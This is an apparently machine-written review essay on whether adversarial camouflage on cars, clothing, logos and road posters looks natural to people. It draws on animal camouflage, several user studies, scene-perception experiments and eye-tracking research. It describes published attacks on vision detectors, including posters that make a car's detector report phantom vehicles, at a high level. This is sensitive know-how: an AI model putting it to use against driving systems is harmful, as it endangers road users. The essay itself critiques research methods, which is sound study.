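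### Two disguises borrowed from animals

A moth that matches the bark it sits on goes unseen. Biologists call this crypsis, or background matching. In masquerade, an animal instead looks like something predators have no interest in, such as a twig or a bird dropping. *Finding a signal hidden among noise* explains that crypsis depends on avoiding detection, while masquerade still works after detection because the predator mistakes the animal for something else.

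*A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* describes an experiment that separated looking like an object from matching the background. Chicks met twig-like caterpillars on a blank surface, where the caterpillars had nothing to blend into. Chicks familiar with twigs approached more slowly and handled the caterpillars more cautiously than chicks that were not. According to *Role of body size and shape in animal camouflage*, though, animals that imitate common things, such as dried leaves, still have to sit where those things occur.

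Fang, Gong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, 2026) applied both ideas to vehicles in photographs. Their "image-level" strategy, which they compare to a chameleon, copies the area right around the vehicle. Their "scene-level" strategy, which they compare to a grasshopper that resembles a dry leaf, copies something typical of that kind of scene. An aeroplane is made to look like the sky, a boat on a lake like water, and a car in a parking lot like trees.

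The grasshopper comparison is loose because a leaf-like grasshopper also has roughly the shape of a leaf, so a predator can mistake it for one. Fang and colleagues deliberately preserve the vehicle's shape. A car with the colours of a tree therefore still looks like a car, and it would seem ordinary only if it resembled other cars.

### When the vehicle moves

A vehicle painted to match its immediate background stops blending in when it drives away. A van painted to match a hedge, for example, stands out in front of a brick wall. Fang and colleagues point out that a moving vehicle would need continual repainting.

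Even a parked vehicle has a different background for each viewer, such as a hedge for one and the road for another. *GANmouflage* (Guo, Collins and colleagues, 2022) computed textures that hide objects from people rather than from models. It kept each object in one place and assumed a single lighting condition, but still notes that no single texture can perfectly hide an object from every viewpoint. Its textures hid objects better than earlier methods did, but the study tested how well people could find the objects, not how natural the objects looked once found.

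Movement also helps people pick out an object from its background, although matching the background can still slow them down. Hall, Baddeley and colleagues (2017), in *Camouflaging moving objects*, asked students to find an ellipse among moving circles and report which way it pointed. The students took about a quarter of a second longer when the shapes and the background had similar patterns than when only one of them had a pattern. But ten of the eleven students got at least 90% of the answers right. *Background matching can reduce responsiveness of jumping spiders to stimuli in motion* found that the spiders also detected moving shapes less well when the shapes matched the background.

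In Hall and colleagues' experiment, the matching shapes moved across a background that matched them everywhere. A vehicle that matches a wood would stop matching its surroundings when it drove into a town.

The scene-level strategy should avoid this problem, because a car patterned after trees should blend in wherever there are trees. To test this, Fang and colleagues pasted two vehicles from each type of scene into five other backgrounds of the same type, with different weather and seasons. A detector's average precision was 99.5% for the unaltered vehicles and 38.2% for the altered ones. The patterns therefore still worked against the detector in new places, but nobody rated how natural they looked there.

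### How people rated a pattern taken from the background

Xie and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to rate the naturalness of seven patterns on a simulated vehicle. They generated the images from 100 randomly chosen settings, which covered conditions such as the camera position and the light. These were the average scores:

| Pattern | Score |
|---|---|
| Background (colours derived from street scenes) | 6.35 |
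| LAP (based on cartoons) | 5.38 |
| NAP (made with an image generator) | 5.37 |
| TPA | 4.42 |
| FCA | 3.13 |
| TCEGA | 2.26 |
| CAMOU | 1.65 |

The scale probably ran from 0 to 10. Xie and colleagues did not include the unpainted vehicle, so it is unclear how close 6.35 is to an ordinary vehicle's score.

The background pattern came first by almost a point, but it was only the starting point for an attack, before the researchers changed it to mislead models. They calculated it to differ as little as possible from many street scenes at once, using the average squared difference between pixel values. The mean is the single value that minimises this measure. For example, if the background behind one part of the vehicle has values of 60, 120 and 180 in three scenes, the best value for the pattern there is 120.

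A pattern that has to fit many streets tends towards muted, average colours, which are also common on cars. The volunteers may have liked it because it looked like ordinary car paint, whether or not it matched the street behind it. The researchers could have separated these two explanations by also testing an equally muted pattern derived from somewhere else, such as a desert.

The questionnaire may also have favoured plain patterns. Xie and colleagues modelled it on instructions they had written for an AI model, GPT-4o. Those instructions included two scored examples, a bus in normal purple paint that got 10 and a car with a colourful pattern that got 0. If the volunteers saw similar examples, they learned to give colourful patterns low scores.

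Xie and colleagues ran a second test that included their finished attack, UYE. It averaged 6.02, so it still looked fairly natural to people after the changes needed to mislead models. DAC, from *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022), scored highest at 6.13. It also starts from a pattern that matches the background. But UPC, which stays close to a natural picture and does not try to match the street, scored nearly as high, at 5.83.

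The scores changed a good deal between the two tests, although Xie and colleagues describe the same set-up for both. These five patterns appeared in each:

| Pattern | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| LAP | 5.38 | 3.65 |
| NAP | 5.37 | 3.50 |
| TPA | 4.42 | 4.80 |
| FCA | 3.13 | 3.73 |
| CAMOU | 1.65 | 2.42 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.2. CAMOU came last both times, but LAP and NAP fell from the top two places to third and fourth. The scores may have changed because the volunteers were different people, or because the other patterns in the second test changed their standards. Either way, LAP's score fell by 1.7 points, more than the background pattern's lead over it in the first test. There is therefore much stronger evidence that people prefer background-like patterns to mosaics such as CAMOU than that they prefer them to pictures.

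### The Carnegie Mellon user studies

Fang and colleagues ran two studies with people, one mainly about matching and one partly about naturalness. Both used the same 30 photographs. Half came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes photographed mostly from the ground, and half from LINZ, a set of aerial images of Selwyn, New Zealand. Each half had three photographs of each of five types of scene. They do not state in the text how many people took part.

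In the first study, each person answered 15 questions about the image-level strategy and 15 about the scene-level strategy. Each question showed an original photograph, a reference area and three edited versions of the vehicle. One version came from Fang and colleagues' own method, and the others from AdvCam and another attack that imitates a style, Diff-PGD. For the image-level strategy, the reference was the area around the vehicle. For the scene-level strategy, it was an object such as a building. People chose the vehicle that most closely resembled the reference:

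| Strategy | Fang and colleagues | Diff-PGD | AdvCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-level | 53.1% | 36.5% | 10.4% |
| Scene-level | 85.3% | 11.7% | 3.0% |

If people had chosen at random, each method would have got about 33%. The new method was far ahead with the scene-level strategy. With the image-level strategy, it led on the ground photographs but did only about as well as Diff-PGD on the aerial ones. The other two methods were at a disadvantage because they accept only a square sample of the reference style and were designed for a different task.

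Fang and colleagues call the result "improved human-perceived stealthiness", and they define stealthiness as realism that avoids unnatural patterns. But they asked people about resemblance. Someone could correctly pick the car that looks most like a brick building and still think a brick-patterned car is absurd. The 85.3% is therefore evidence that the method copied the reference well, but not that anyone found the result natural.

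The second study came closer to measuring naturalness. In each of ten questions, participants saw the real photograph and three edited vehicles, and chose the vehicle that "best matches the environment / appears most natural in the entire scene". They chose the full version of the image-level method 71.4% of the time for the aerial photographs and 94.6% of the time for the ground photographs.

This wording combines the two properties that need separating, so a person who thought one car matched its surroundings best and another looked most natural had to decide which half of the question to answer. The alternatives were also weakened versions of the researchers' own method. For both the ground and aerial photographs, one alternative lacked the part of the training that makes the vehicle resemble its surroundings. For the ground photographs, the other lacked the part that reproduces the background.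 For the aerial photographs, the other learned everything in one stage instead of two.

Fang and colleagues left out other attacks here because those attacks sometimes distort the vehicle's shape, which could affect how realistic it looks regardless of its colours. Leaving them out makes the comparison of styles fairer, but the comparison doesn't show whether the new method looks more natural than earlier attacks.

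The 94.6% is also only relative, so all three cars could have looked strange. Neither study included the unaltered vehicle as a choice, and the second did not cover the scene-level strategy, so nobody judged whether the tree-like cars looked natural. Fang and colleagues consider the image-level strategy less effective for ground photographs, because the area around a vehicle in the image often includes things far behind it, such as the sky.

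### Measuring fit without asking people

Some researchers make similar claims without any human raters. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing that hides people from detectors on drones. They claim "high perceptual naturalness", but they measured how closely the clothing's colours matched those of the environment. The similarity was 75.32% when training included a component that controls colour and texture, and 64.22% without it.

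Their score combines the distance between colours with histogram intersection, which adds up the overlap between the shares of each colour. Suppose a forest scene is 50% green, 30% brown and 20% grey, and a jacket is 40% green, 20% brown and 40% grey (the numbers are invented). The overlap is:

40% + 20% + 20% = 80%

A checkerboard with the same colours in the same proportions would also get 80%, because this calculation doesn't measure how the colours are arranged. The training set a target for how much the texture should vary, but the similarity score covers only colour.

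The training also steered the patterns towards military colours such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey. People know what such clothing is for, so it may look normal on a soldier but draw attention in a shopping street, even if the grey matches the pavement. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) also uses a fixed set of colours and stays close to existing camouflage designs, but explicitly does not claim that its patterns hide anything in the physical world. It leaves that question, including how people would react, to controlled studies.

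Matching suits a poster on the road better. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues present AdvRoad, which produces posters that look like the road surface but make a car's detection system report a vehicle that isn't there. An earlier attack, AdvPoster, used vivid, abstract patterns for the same purpose.

Wang and colleagues measured "environmental consistency" with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. They compared each street image with and without the poster, so a lower score means a smaller visible change. These are the results for one detector:

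| Poster | LPIPS |
|---|---|
| AdvRoad | 0.147 |
| AdvPoster | 0.193 |
| Photograph of a real vehicle | 0.207 |
| Random pattern | 0.214 |

The order is plausible, but the score also depends on how much of the road the poster covers. AdvRoad's score rose from 0.112 for a poster of 1.5 by 3 metres to 0.163 for one of 2 by 5 metres, although both imitate the road. A large change, such as a parked lorry, can also look more natural than a small one. The supplement to *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) marks each kind of poster as "natural-looking" or not, but this is the researchers' own judgement, and they report no test with drivers or other viewers.

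Printing makes it harder to match the surroundings closely. Wang and colleagues printed a poster on cheap banner fabric, which changed its colours somewhat. The poster still fooled the detector in 49.4% of cases in sunlight, but in only 28.3% in shade. They explain that AdvRoad needs more accurate colours than AdvPoster. People could also notice a poster with the wrong colours, since its rectangular outline would be visible on the road.

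Even so, drivers might take that rectangle for a repair. Road surface belongs on a road, so a poster that imitates it imperfectly can still look like something familiar, while a car that imitates it can't be explained that way.

### Hard to spot but odd once seen

Matching the background and looking natural can even pull in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured naturalness as the average squared difference between the pixels of a simulated person and those of the scene, with lower values counting as more natural. They tested three landscapes:

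| | Winter valley | Forest | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with no added pattern | 857.62 | 729.41 | 1377.10 |
| Person covered in DAC | 327.00 | 298.61 | 524.63 |

By this measure, a person covered from head to foot in a computed pattern scores as more natural than the same person without it, in all three places. An invisible person would get the best possible score, zero. The measure may help predict how hard someone is to find, but it does not measure naturalness.

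The same difference applies to cars. A white car on dark asphalt is easy to spot but looks ordinary. A car painted to look like asphalt and tree trunks might take longer to spot, but anyone who noticed it would probably wonder why somebody had painted it that way. Matching the surroundings would then make fewer people notice the attack, but those who noticed it would be more suspicious.

Some results are hard to interpret because people who fail to report a painted car may have overlooked it, or may have seen it and thought nothing of it. Biologists have the same difficulty with cuttlefish that resemble rocks. *Finding a signal hidden among noise* notes that it is hard to show that a predator mistakes the cuttlefish for a rock, rather than failing to pick it out from the rocks around it.

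The high score for Xie and colleagues' background pattern seems to conflict with PAN, where the background made no significant difference to naturalness. But none of PAN's patterns was designed to fit one of its two paved settings rather than the other. Even if they had used fitted patterns, the averages for the two places could have hidden the effect, as in this invented example:

| | Crossroads | Parking lot |
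|---|---|---|
| Pattern fitted to the crossroads | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Pattern fitted to the parking lot | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Each pattern looks more natural in its own setting, but the average naturalness is the same in both settings. PAN's result is therefore compatible with a benefit from matching a pattern to its setting, though it doesn't establish one. Xie and colleagues' test doesn't establish one either, because their background pattern differed from the others in much more than how well it fit the street.

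A direct test would use patterns fitted to two very different places, such as a forest road and a city street, and show a car with each pattern, and an unpainted car, in both places. One group of people would search for the car as quickly as possible, and another would be shown where it is and rate how natural it looks. If a fitted pattern slowed the search but did not improve the ratings, it would be hiding the car without making it look more natural.

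## Does the meaning of the picture on an object affect how natural it looks?

A car with a cat painted on its door doesn't match a street, a forest or a desert, but people may accept it because they know some owners decorate their cars. Many attackers rely on this acceptance. Of the 20 papers in Li and colleagues' survey that claimed their attacks were natural or stealthy, 11 argued that the attack closely imitated a natural image. Li and colleagues object that nobody had shown that every natural image would make an attack look natural. A realistic picture of a shark may still look out of place on an ambulance.

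### How an attack comes to resemble a picture

The researcher chooses a picture, such as a dog, and a computer adjusts the pattern in many small steps. In simplified form, each step tries to lower this total:

total = how well the model still recognises the object + λ × how far the pattern has strayed from the picture

The number λ sets the balance between the two aims. A large λ keeps the dog easy to recognise but gives the computer less freedom to mislead the model. When λ is zero, nothing keeps the pattern looking like a dog.

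Three of the attacks in PAN (UPC, DAS and AdvCam) use a picture. The attacker can choose almost any picture, so it matters whether some look more natural on a car than others.

### PAN's ten pictures

Li and colleagues used ten pictures: a smiley face, a cat, Pikachu, Hello Kitty, two dogs, two birds and two flowers. The picture significantly affected naturalness (p < .001), but the model used to compute the attack did not (p = .717).

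The cat got the best ratings. Li and colleagues calculated how much each attack would gain if it used the cat instead of the picture associated with its original design:

| Attack | Original picture | Gain with the cat | Approximate gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPC | bird | 8.09% | 0.20 |
| AdvCam | Pikachu | 6.01% | 0.15 |
| DAS | smiley face | 5.04% | 0.12 |

The last column assumes that each original picture scored about the same as its attack's average. On that assumption, switching to the cat closes only about a seventh of the naturalness gap between UPC and a clean car, and a smaller share of the gap for the other two attacks. Changing the viewing conditions could improve naturalness more than four times as much as switching to the cat did.

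These small gains may be slightly overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the cat for its top ratings. The images of UPC with the cat also show the car from different views than those with the bird. Unless the researchers spread the views evenly over the pictures, some of the cat's advantage could come from better viewing conditions. Still, the cat got better ratings than the original picture with all three attacks.

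Not every attack appeared with every picture, which makes the overall test harder to interpret. DAS and AdvCam used only five of the ten: the smiley face, the cat, Pikachu, one dog and one bird. Suppose the picture made no difference at all, so that each attack got its usual average whatever it showed. DAS and AdvCam have about twice as many images per picture as UPC, so the averages would be:

five shared pictures: (2.48 + 2 × 2.44 + 2 × 2.30) ÷ 5 = 2.39

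five pictures used only with UPC: 2.48

The second set would seem more natural by 0.09 points only because the lower-rated attacks never used it. If the analysis also included the painted cars, this false gap would grow to about 0.20 points, which could be statistically significant by itself with so many images. The cat's first place can't be due to this imbalance, though, because the cat is one of the five shared pictures, and the imbalance would have lowered its score.

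The pictures also differ in colour, outline and amount of detail, and any of these could affect how natural a picture looks on a car door. The raters who thought Pikachu looked strangely attached may have been reacting to the picture's shape rather than the character. Researchers could keep these features constant by putting the same picture on different objects. If people found a cat more natural on a pet shop's van than on a police car of the same shape and colour, the difference would have to come from what the cat means there.

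### The follow-up with 28 people

Li and colleagues suspected that naturalness depended on the relationship between the picture and the car, so they ran a second study to check. They recruited 28 people on campus (16 women and 12 men, with an average age of 21.3) and divided them into two groups of 14. Each person judged all 45 possible pairs of ten pictures, which took about five minutes.

One group saw the pictures and the cars separately and answered the question "Attaching which semantic picture to the car would be more natural". The other group saw only the pictures and chose the one that seemed more natural. A picture got a point each time somebody preferred it, so each group gave out 45 × 14 = 630 points. These pictures got the most:

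| Question | Top three pictures |
|---|---|
| Which would be more natural on the car? | cat, dog, Pikachu |
| Which picture is more natural? | flower, bird, cat |

The cat ranked well in both groups. Pikachu was in the top three only when people thought about a car, while the flower and the bird were there only when people did not.

In interviews afterwards, a participant from the car group said they thought more about what the pictures meant. One from the other group said they paid more attention to the pictures' "structural meanings", probably meaning how they were drawn or composed. Li and colleagues concluded that the car had changed what people paid attention to, and therefore their judgements.

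The results fit that explanation, but the group that had a car in mind also answered a different question. "Natural" may not have meant the same thing in both questions. People who saw only pictures may have understood it as "from nature" or "lifelike", since flowers, birds and cats occur in nature and Pikachu does not. Asking what would be natural to attach to a car points people towards custom and taste instead. To isolate the effect of the car, the researchers could have asked one group which picture would look more natural on a car and another which would look more natural on a lunchbox.

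The car group also had to imagine the picture on a car, so they could ignore the curve of the door, the lighting and any distortion from an attack. This makes the study better than the PAN ratings for testing the effect of meaning, but less useful for predicting how a finished car would look.

Li and colleagues compared the groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. The result was significant (Z = −3.724, p < .001), but they do not say which values they compared. The values cannot have been the ten pictures' total points. A Z so far from zero would require almost every total in one group to be lower than every total in the other, which is impossible because both groups gave out the same 630 points.

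If the test compared individual judgements, it treated the 630 in each group as independent, even though each person made 45 of them. Somebody who loves cats will choose the cat in all nine pairs that include it, and those nine answers reflect a single preference. With only 14 people in a group, a few such people could decide the ranking. Using one score per person would avoid the problem, but the result would apply only to what that score measured, such as the points each person gave to the cat.

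A safer method would be to measure how much the two groups' rankings differ and then repeatedly reassign the 28 people to two groups at random, keeping each person's 45 answers together. If random groups rarely differed as much as the real ones, the difference would probably not be due to chance. There are about 40 million ways to divide 28 people into two groups of 14, so even this small study would allow a precise test. This method would not solve the problem of the different questions.

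### Objects that don't belong in a scene

Psychologists have studied a related question for decades: what happens when people see something in a place where it doesn't belong? Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, proposed that a scene looks wrong when an object breaks one of five relations with its setting. They illustrated these with a fire hydrant:

- Support: the hydrant floats in the air.
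- Interposition: a building behind the hydrant shows through it.
- Probability: the hydrant is in a kitchen.
- Position: the hydrant is in a street, but on top of a mailbox.
- Size: the hydrant is bigger than a building.

In their first experiment, 96 students read the name of an object and then saw a line drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes to a second spot. A dot then marked a place in the scene, and they answered whether the named object had been there. They missed it 24.9% of the time when it was in a normal place and 45.0% when it broke at least one relation. Other objects in the same scene were no harder to recognise, so one misplaced object, such as a sofa in a street, did not disrupt people's understanding of the whole scene.

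The second experiment asked 48 people to detect the violations. This time the dot came before the scene, so they knew where to look and what object to expect. They detected 88% of the violations and wrongly reported violations in 10.3% of normal cases. A single glance was therefore enough for people to judge that something didn't belong, at least when they were looking for violations.

A picture on a car is most like a violation of probability, because it concerns which things usually appear together. Such violations had one of the weaker effects on recognition. Biederman and colleagues calculated d′, a measure of how well people distinguish present objects from absent ones, after correcting for object size and other factors. It was 1.70 for normal objects, 1.42 for improbable ones and 0.61 for objects of the wrong size.

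There is also some doubt whether people really saw misplaced objects less well. Võ and Henderson (2009), in *Does gravity matter?*, point out that Biederman and colleagues asked for an answer after the scene had gone. Somebody who glimpsed an unclear shape in a kitchen may have answered "no" to "fire hydrant" because a hydrant seemed unlikely there. People in the 1982 experiment were less likely to report an absent object by mistake when it would have been improbable in that scene, so they did take plausibility into account.

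Võ and Henderson recorded eye movements instead, which don't depend on a verbal answer. They asked 24 students to memorise 20 computer-made scenes, each shown for 15 seconds. A kitchen might have a pot on the stove in one version and an office printer there in another. The objects that fit the scene and those that didn't were in the same position, similar in size and, according to a computer model, about equally eye-catching in brightness, colour and contrast.

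People took about as long to first look at an unfitting object (4.1 seconds on average) as at a fitting one (3.8 seconds), a difference well within chance. Once they did look, they looked at an unfitting object for longer, 798 milliseconds on the first visit compared with 586. A second experiment, in which 24 other students searched for the objects as quickly as possible, again found no sign that unfitting objects attracted the eyes from a distance.

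Some researchers have found that people look early at objects that don't belong in a scene, but the review *The Changing Landscape* describes the results on this question as mixed. In a famous 1978 study, people looked early at an octopus in a farmyard. Võ and Henderson note that the study's drawings contained few objects and a lot of empty space, which could have made the octopus easy to pick out.

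How well an object fits a scene is a matter of degree, though most of these studies only divide objects into those that fit and those that don't. *Exploring the Semantic-Inconsistency Effect in Scenes Using a Continuous Measure of Linguistic-Semantic Similarity* calculated how closely each object's name was related in meaning to the type of scene and to the other objects in it. The 21 adults in the study looked more at objects that fitted very well or very badly than at those in between, so looking more at an object doesn't necessarily mean that it seems out of place.

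### What carries over to a picture on a car

These findings apply only loosely to decorations. Biederman and colleagues specify that their five relations concern how objects are arranged, not the objects' features. Pikachu is an unusual decoration for a car, but the car is still on a street, with the right size and position, so the image breaks none of the five relations.

A fire hydrant in a kitchen also has no obvious explanation, whereas people can attribute a cartoon on a car to its owner's taste. Participants in the scene experiments did not rate naturalness or judge whether someone had tampered with an object.

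If Võ and Henderson's result applied to decorations, an unsuitable meaning would not make a passer-by turn to look at a picture, but it would keep the attention of someone who had already looked. Bright colours could still attract the eye. Võ and Henderson deliberately kept such visual differences small, whereas a large cartoon on a grey street usually stands out whatever it means.

### Familiar logos

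A logo on a shirt is easier to explain than many other pictures because people expect to see logos on clothing. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this in an attack called LoSA, which keeps the outline of a real logo but fills it with a computed pattern of two blended colours. The attack tries to make models that match pictures to text give the same wrong answer for an ordinary photograph and an infrared one. In one example, the logo of the note-taking app Evernote, an elephant's head, leads the models to answer "elephant".

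LoSA produced the chosen answer in both kinds of image in 29% to 90% of cases, depending on the collection of photographs. None of the four methods the researchers compared it with exceeded 10%. These were a random patch and three attacks (TOUAP, UNIPatch and CDUPatch) originally designed to fool detectors in visible and infrared light.

People also rated LoSA more natural on average than any of these four, in both kinds of image and among both men and women. The AI model GPT-6.1 Sol put it first too. Zhang and colleagues claim only an improvement in relative plausibility on the images they tested.

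The caution is justified because the comparison favoured LoSA. None of the four rival attacks is designed to look like anything familiar. Zhang and colleagues discuss Hu's animal-like patches but did not include them in the test. They also compared LoSA only with other attacks, not with the same logos in their normal colours. Testing an ordinary Evernote logo would have shown how much the new colours reduced naturalness, and how often a model outputs "elephant" simply because the logo shows one, which many people would not consider a mistake.

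The researchers also pasted the logos onto photographs digitally rather than putting them on real clothes, and a logo's edges could extend beyond the person or object it was supposed to be on. A logo that hangs partly in the air looks wrong whatever it depicts, much like Biederman's floating hydrant. It is also unclear what standard people could have used to judge the infrared images, since few of them will have seen how a printed logo normally looks in infrared.

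The ratings are evidence that people prefer a recoloured logo to a patch with no recognisable meaning. They don't show whether people prefer the logo because of its meaning, since the logos also had neater outlines and simpler colours. Comparing the logos with meaningless shapes that have equally neat outlines and the same colours would help separate these explanations.

### Culture and familiarity

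Whether a picture seems to belong on an object also depends on what people are used to. Xie and colleagues mention *itasha*, cars covered in anime characters. These cars have become more acceptable within about twenty years. The word literally means "painful car" in Japanese, and the pain includes the embarrassment of driving one in public, according to Malay Mail (2025). The South China Morning Post reports that the cars had a misfit image when they first appeared in Japan, but attitudes began to change as anime became mainstream.

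A yearly show in Tokyo now features up to 1,000 *itasha*, cars decorated with cartoon characters, according to AFP's *Japan's 'cringeworthy' cartoon cars make image U-turn*. A 26-year-old owner interviewed for the article compared having one to having a character's picture on your phone. Malay Mail describes a similar but slower change in attitudes in Malaysia, where *itasha* carried a stigma almost two decades ago.

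These are news reports about attitudes, and nobody in them rated how natural a car looked. But they suggest that a naturalness score for a cartoon car could go out of date even if the image and the procedure stayed the same. The score could also depend on the place, since a car with a large anime character would look ordinary in the car park of the Tokyo show but might look strange in a village where nobody had seen one before.

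People can accept something as normal without seeing it often. Someone who has seen only one *itasha* may still know what it is, and so have an innocent explanation for the next one. Attackers could therefore benefit even where such cars are rare, as long as people have heard of them.

Familiarity could also work against an attacker. Fans know what colour Pikachu should be, and many people know how a famous logo normally looks, so they may notice distortions that someone unfamiliar with the character or brand would accept as part of the design. A fan could therefore find the picture a more reasonable decoration than a stranger would, but find it less natural once an attack had altered it. As a first check, Li and colleagues' data could be used to compare UPC with the harmless paintings and see whether UPC's distortions lowered the ratings more for Pikachu and Hello Kitty than for a generic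 bird or flower.

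## What do eye movements reveal about judged naturalness?

In Võ and Henderson's study, students looked longer at an object that didn't belong in a scene once they had found it. An adversarial pattern on a car might hold people's gaze in the same way. Li and colleagues checked for this in PAN by recording where people looked during the 2.5 seconds before they rated each image.

### From eye movements to a gaze map

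When people look at a picture, their eyes rest on one spot, often for about a third of a second, and then jump to another. Researchers call the rests fixations and the jumps saccades.

PAN's eye tracker recorded about 60 gaze points a second, or about 150 points each time a person viewed an image. Li and colleagues blurred these points and added them up to make one gaze map per image:

S(k, l) = (1 ÷ C) × Σ exp(−[(k − a)² + (l − b)²] ÷ σ²)

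Here (k, l) is a place in the image and (a, b) is one recorded gaze point. The sum Σ covers all the points from everyone who viewed the image. Each point adds 1 to the map at its own position, 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at twice that distance. Dividing by C makes the map's values add up to 1. A long look at one place produces many points there, so the map reflects how long people looked as well as where.

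Li and colleagues give the blur's σ as 0.33 without a unit. A wider blur would make every map look less concentrated, but images can still be compared if all the maps used the same blur.

### PAN's two measures of gaze

Li and colleagues measured concentration as the standard deviation of the values in the gaze map. Suppose a map has only four cells. If each contains a quarter of the gaze, the values are all 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0. If the values are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is:

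√[(0.45² + 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.15²) ÷ 4] = √0.0675 ≈ 0.26

This measure doesn't depend on where the cells are. Someone who looks only at the car's two headlights could get the same score as someone who splits the same viewing time between the car and a distant lamp post.

The measure of focus on the vehicle is the sum of the gaze map's values in the cells the car covers. If the car covers the cell with 0.7 and one of the cells with 0.1, its share of the gaze is 80%.

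Li and colleagues found that people rated attacks as less natural when gaze was more concentrated (p < .05) and when more of it fell on the vehicle (p < .001). They give no effect sizes, so the relationships could be strong or very weak. With PAN's 1,920 images of attacked cars, a correlation of only about 0.08 would reach p < .001, and it would account for less than 1% of the variation in naturalness. This estimate is rough, because Li and colleagues used analysis of variance and don't explain how they divided the images into groups.

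*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* argues that people automatically look at conspicuous things such as distortions. To avoid drawing their gaze, the attack (DAS) preserves the outlines of a familiar picture and smooths the differences between neighbouring pixels. If this had worked as intended, DAS should have stood out from the other attacks in these recordings, but Li and colleagues found no distinctive gaze pattern for it (p = .967 on average).

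The average p-value is so high that no single comparison could have had a low one. Even if the average covers eight comparisons (two measures for each of the four other attacks), none of the p-values could be below about .74. The result gives no support to the idea that DAS escaped people's attention, though it doesn't prove that they looked at DAS exactly as they looked at the others.

### The discarded recordings

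Li and colleagues discarded 27.58% of the gaze data, or about four of the 15 viewings per image on average, because the eye tracker had failed or the participant had not concentrated on the picture. They also removed recordings of people who had looked at "too small an area".

That last rule is a problem for a study of concentrated gaze, because it removes the recordings in which gaze was most concentrated. Some of those people may have been staring at a blank part of the screen, but others may have been unable to look away from a strange pattern, which is the behaviour the study was meant to detect. Li and colleagues don't report the minimum area or how many recordings they removed for falling below it.

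Losing viewers can also change the map itself. One person's map has only a few bright spots, while a map that combines ten people usually covers more of the image. An image that lost more of its viewers would therefore tend to have a more concentrated map, regardless of what the image showed.

### Could distance explain the result?

A car that is closer to the camera fills more of the picture. Halving the distance roughly doubles the car's width and height, so it covers about four times the area. If a car covers 10% of the picture at 10 metres, it covers about 40% at 5 metres. Even someone whose eyes wandered at random would then look at the nearer car four times as much. People also rated nearer cars as less natural, so distance alone could produce a link between gaze on the vehicle and low naturalness, as in this invented example:

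| Image | Distance | Gaze on the car | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 metres | 80% | 2.3 |
| B | 5 metres | 70% | 2.3 |
| C | 10 metres | 50% | 2.7 |
| D | 10 metres | 40% | 2.7 |

Over all four images, more gaze on the car goes with lower naturalness. At either distance, however, the amount of gaze makes no difference.

Distance is a less likely explanation for the result on concentration. If people look mostly at the car, their gaze covers a smaller area when the car is distant, which makes the map more concentrated. But people rated distant cars as more natural, so distance would tend to link concentrated maps with higher ratings, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. Darkness is a better candidate, because people may look mainly at the lit parts of a night scene, and they rated night images as less natural.

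The released data could separate these explanations, because every attack appears in the same 384 views as the clean car. For each view, a researcher could calculate:

extra gaze = gaze on the attacked car − gaze on the clean car

lost naturalness = clean car's score − attacked car's score

The two cars are seen at the same distance, in the same light and from the same angle, and they cover almost the same area, except where MeshAdv has changed the car's shape. If the images with more extra gaze also lost more naturalness, this could not be just because distance or darkness changes how people look at and rate every car. The same subtraction would work for concentration. To measure gaze on the vehicle, the researcher would need to outline the car in each view, but the same outline would work for nearly all seven conditions.

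The released data can't show whether the people who stared most at a pattern also rated it lowest. To protect participants' privacy, Li and colleagues released only gaze maps and rating distributions that combine data from several people.

### Looking in order to judge

PAN's participants knew they would have to rate each image, and the instructions told them to focus on it and evaluate its naturalness. They may therefore have searched the car for flaws.

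Asking people to judge whether a video is AI-generated can change where they look. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, showed 40 people five-second videos, half of them real and half AI-generated. Participants described each of the first 20 videos in a sentence, then judged whether each of the next 20 was AI-generated. When they were judging AI-generated videos, their fixations were shorter and their eyes jumped farther between fixations.

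In one generated video, a burning stick burst a balloon while a nearby apparatus went from having one stick to two. People who only had to describe the video looked mostly at the balloon, while those checking for AI looked more at the faulty apparatus. Everyone did the two tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness could partly explain the overall differences between the tasks.

*GazeVaLM* (2026) recorded people's eye movements as they looked at real and AI-generated X-rays. The task also affected the number of fixations more than the image's authenticity did. People made an average of 75.5 fixations per image when diagnosing and 26.8 when judging whether the image was real, mostly because diagnosis took three times as long. During diagnosis, they made an average of 77.6 fixations per generated image and 73.3 per real one.

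PAN's results describe how people look at a car they are about to judge. They may not apply to a passer-by or to a driver watching the traffic. Recording gaze in a driving simulator would be a better way to study what drivers look at.

### Gaze on edited and generated images

Other eye-tracking studies give some support to the idea that people look at a smaller area when a picture seems wrong. *Unveiling the Truth* (Cartella, Cuculo and colleagues, 2024) compared 100 real photographs with three edited versions of each. In the first version, an image generator redrew about half of the picture. In the second, it replaced an object with another of the same kind, such as a bed with a different bed. In the third, it also replaced an object, but it followed a written instruction and could change other parts of the picture.

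The 20 participants each saw 100 images for five seconds per image. They knew they had to judge whether each image was authentic, and they rated its realism afterwards. Cartella and colleagues had removed photographs containing text, faces or animals, because these attract the eye in any picture.

They measured how widely gaze was spread with entropy, which is low when gaze is concentrated. If p is the share of gaze in each cell of a map:

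entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

The even four-cell map from the earlier example has an entropy of 2 bits, and the uneven one has about 1.36. Entropy was significantly lower for all three kinds of edited image than for the originals.

The differences were small, though. Cartella and colleagues used a Mann–Whitney test, whose result can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen map of a real photograph has higher entropy than a randomly chosen map of an edited one. With no difference, the chance would be 50%. It works out at these figures:

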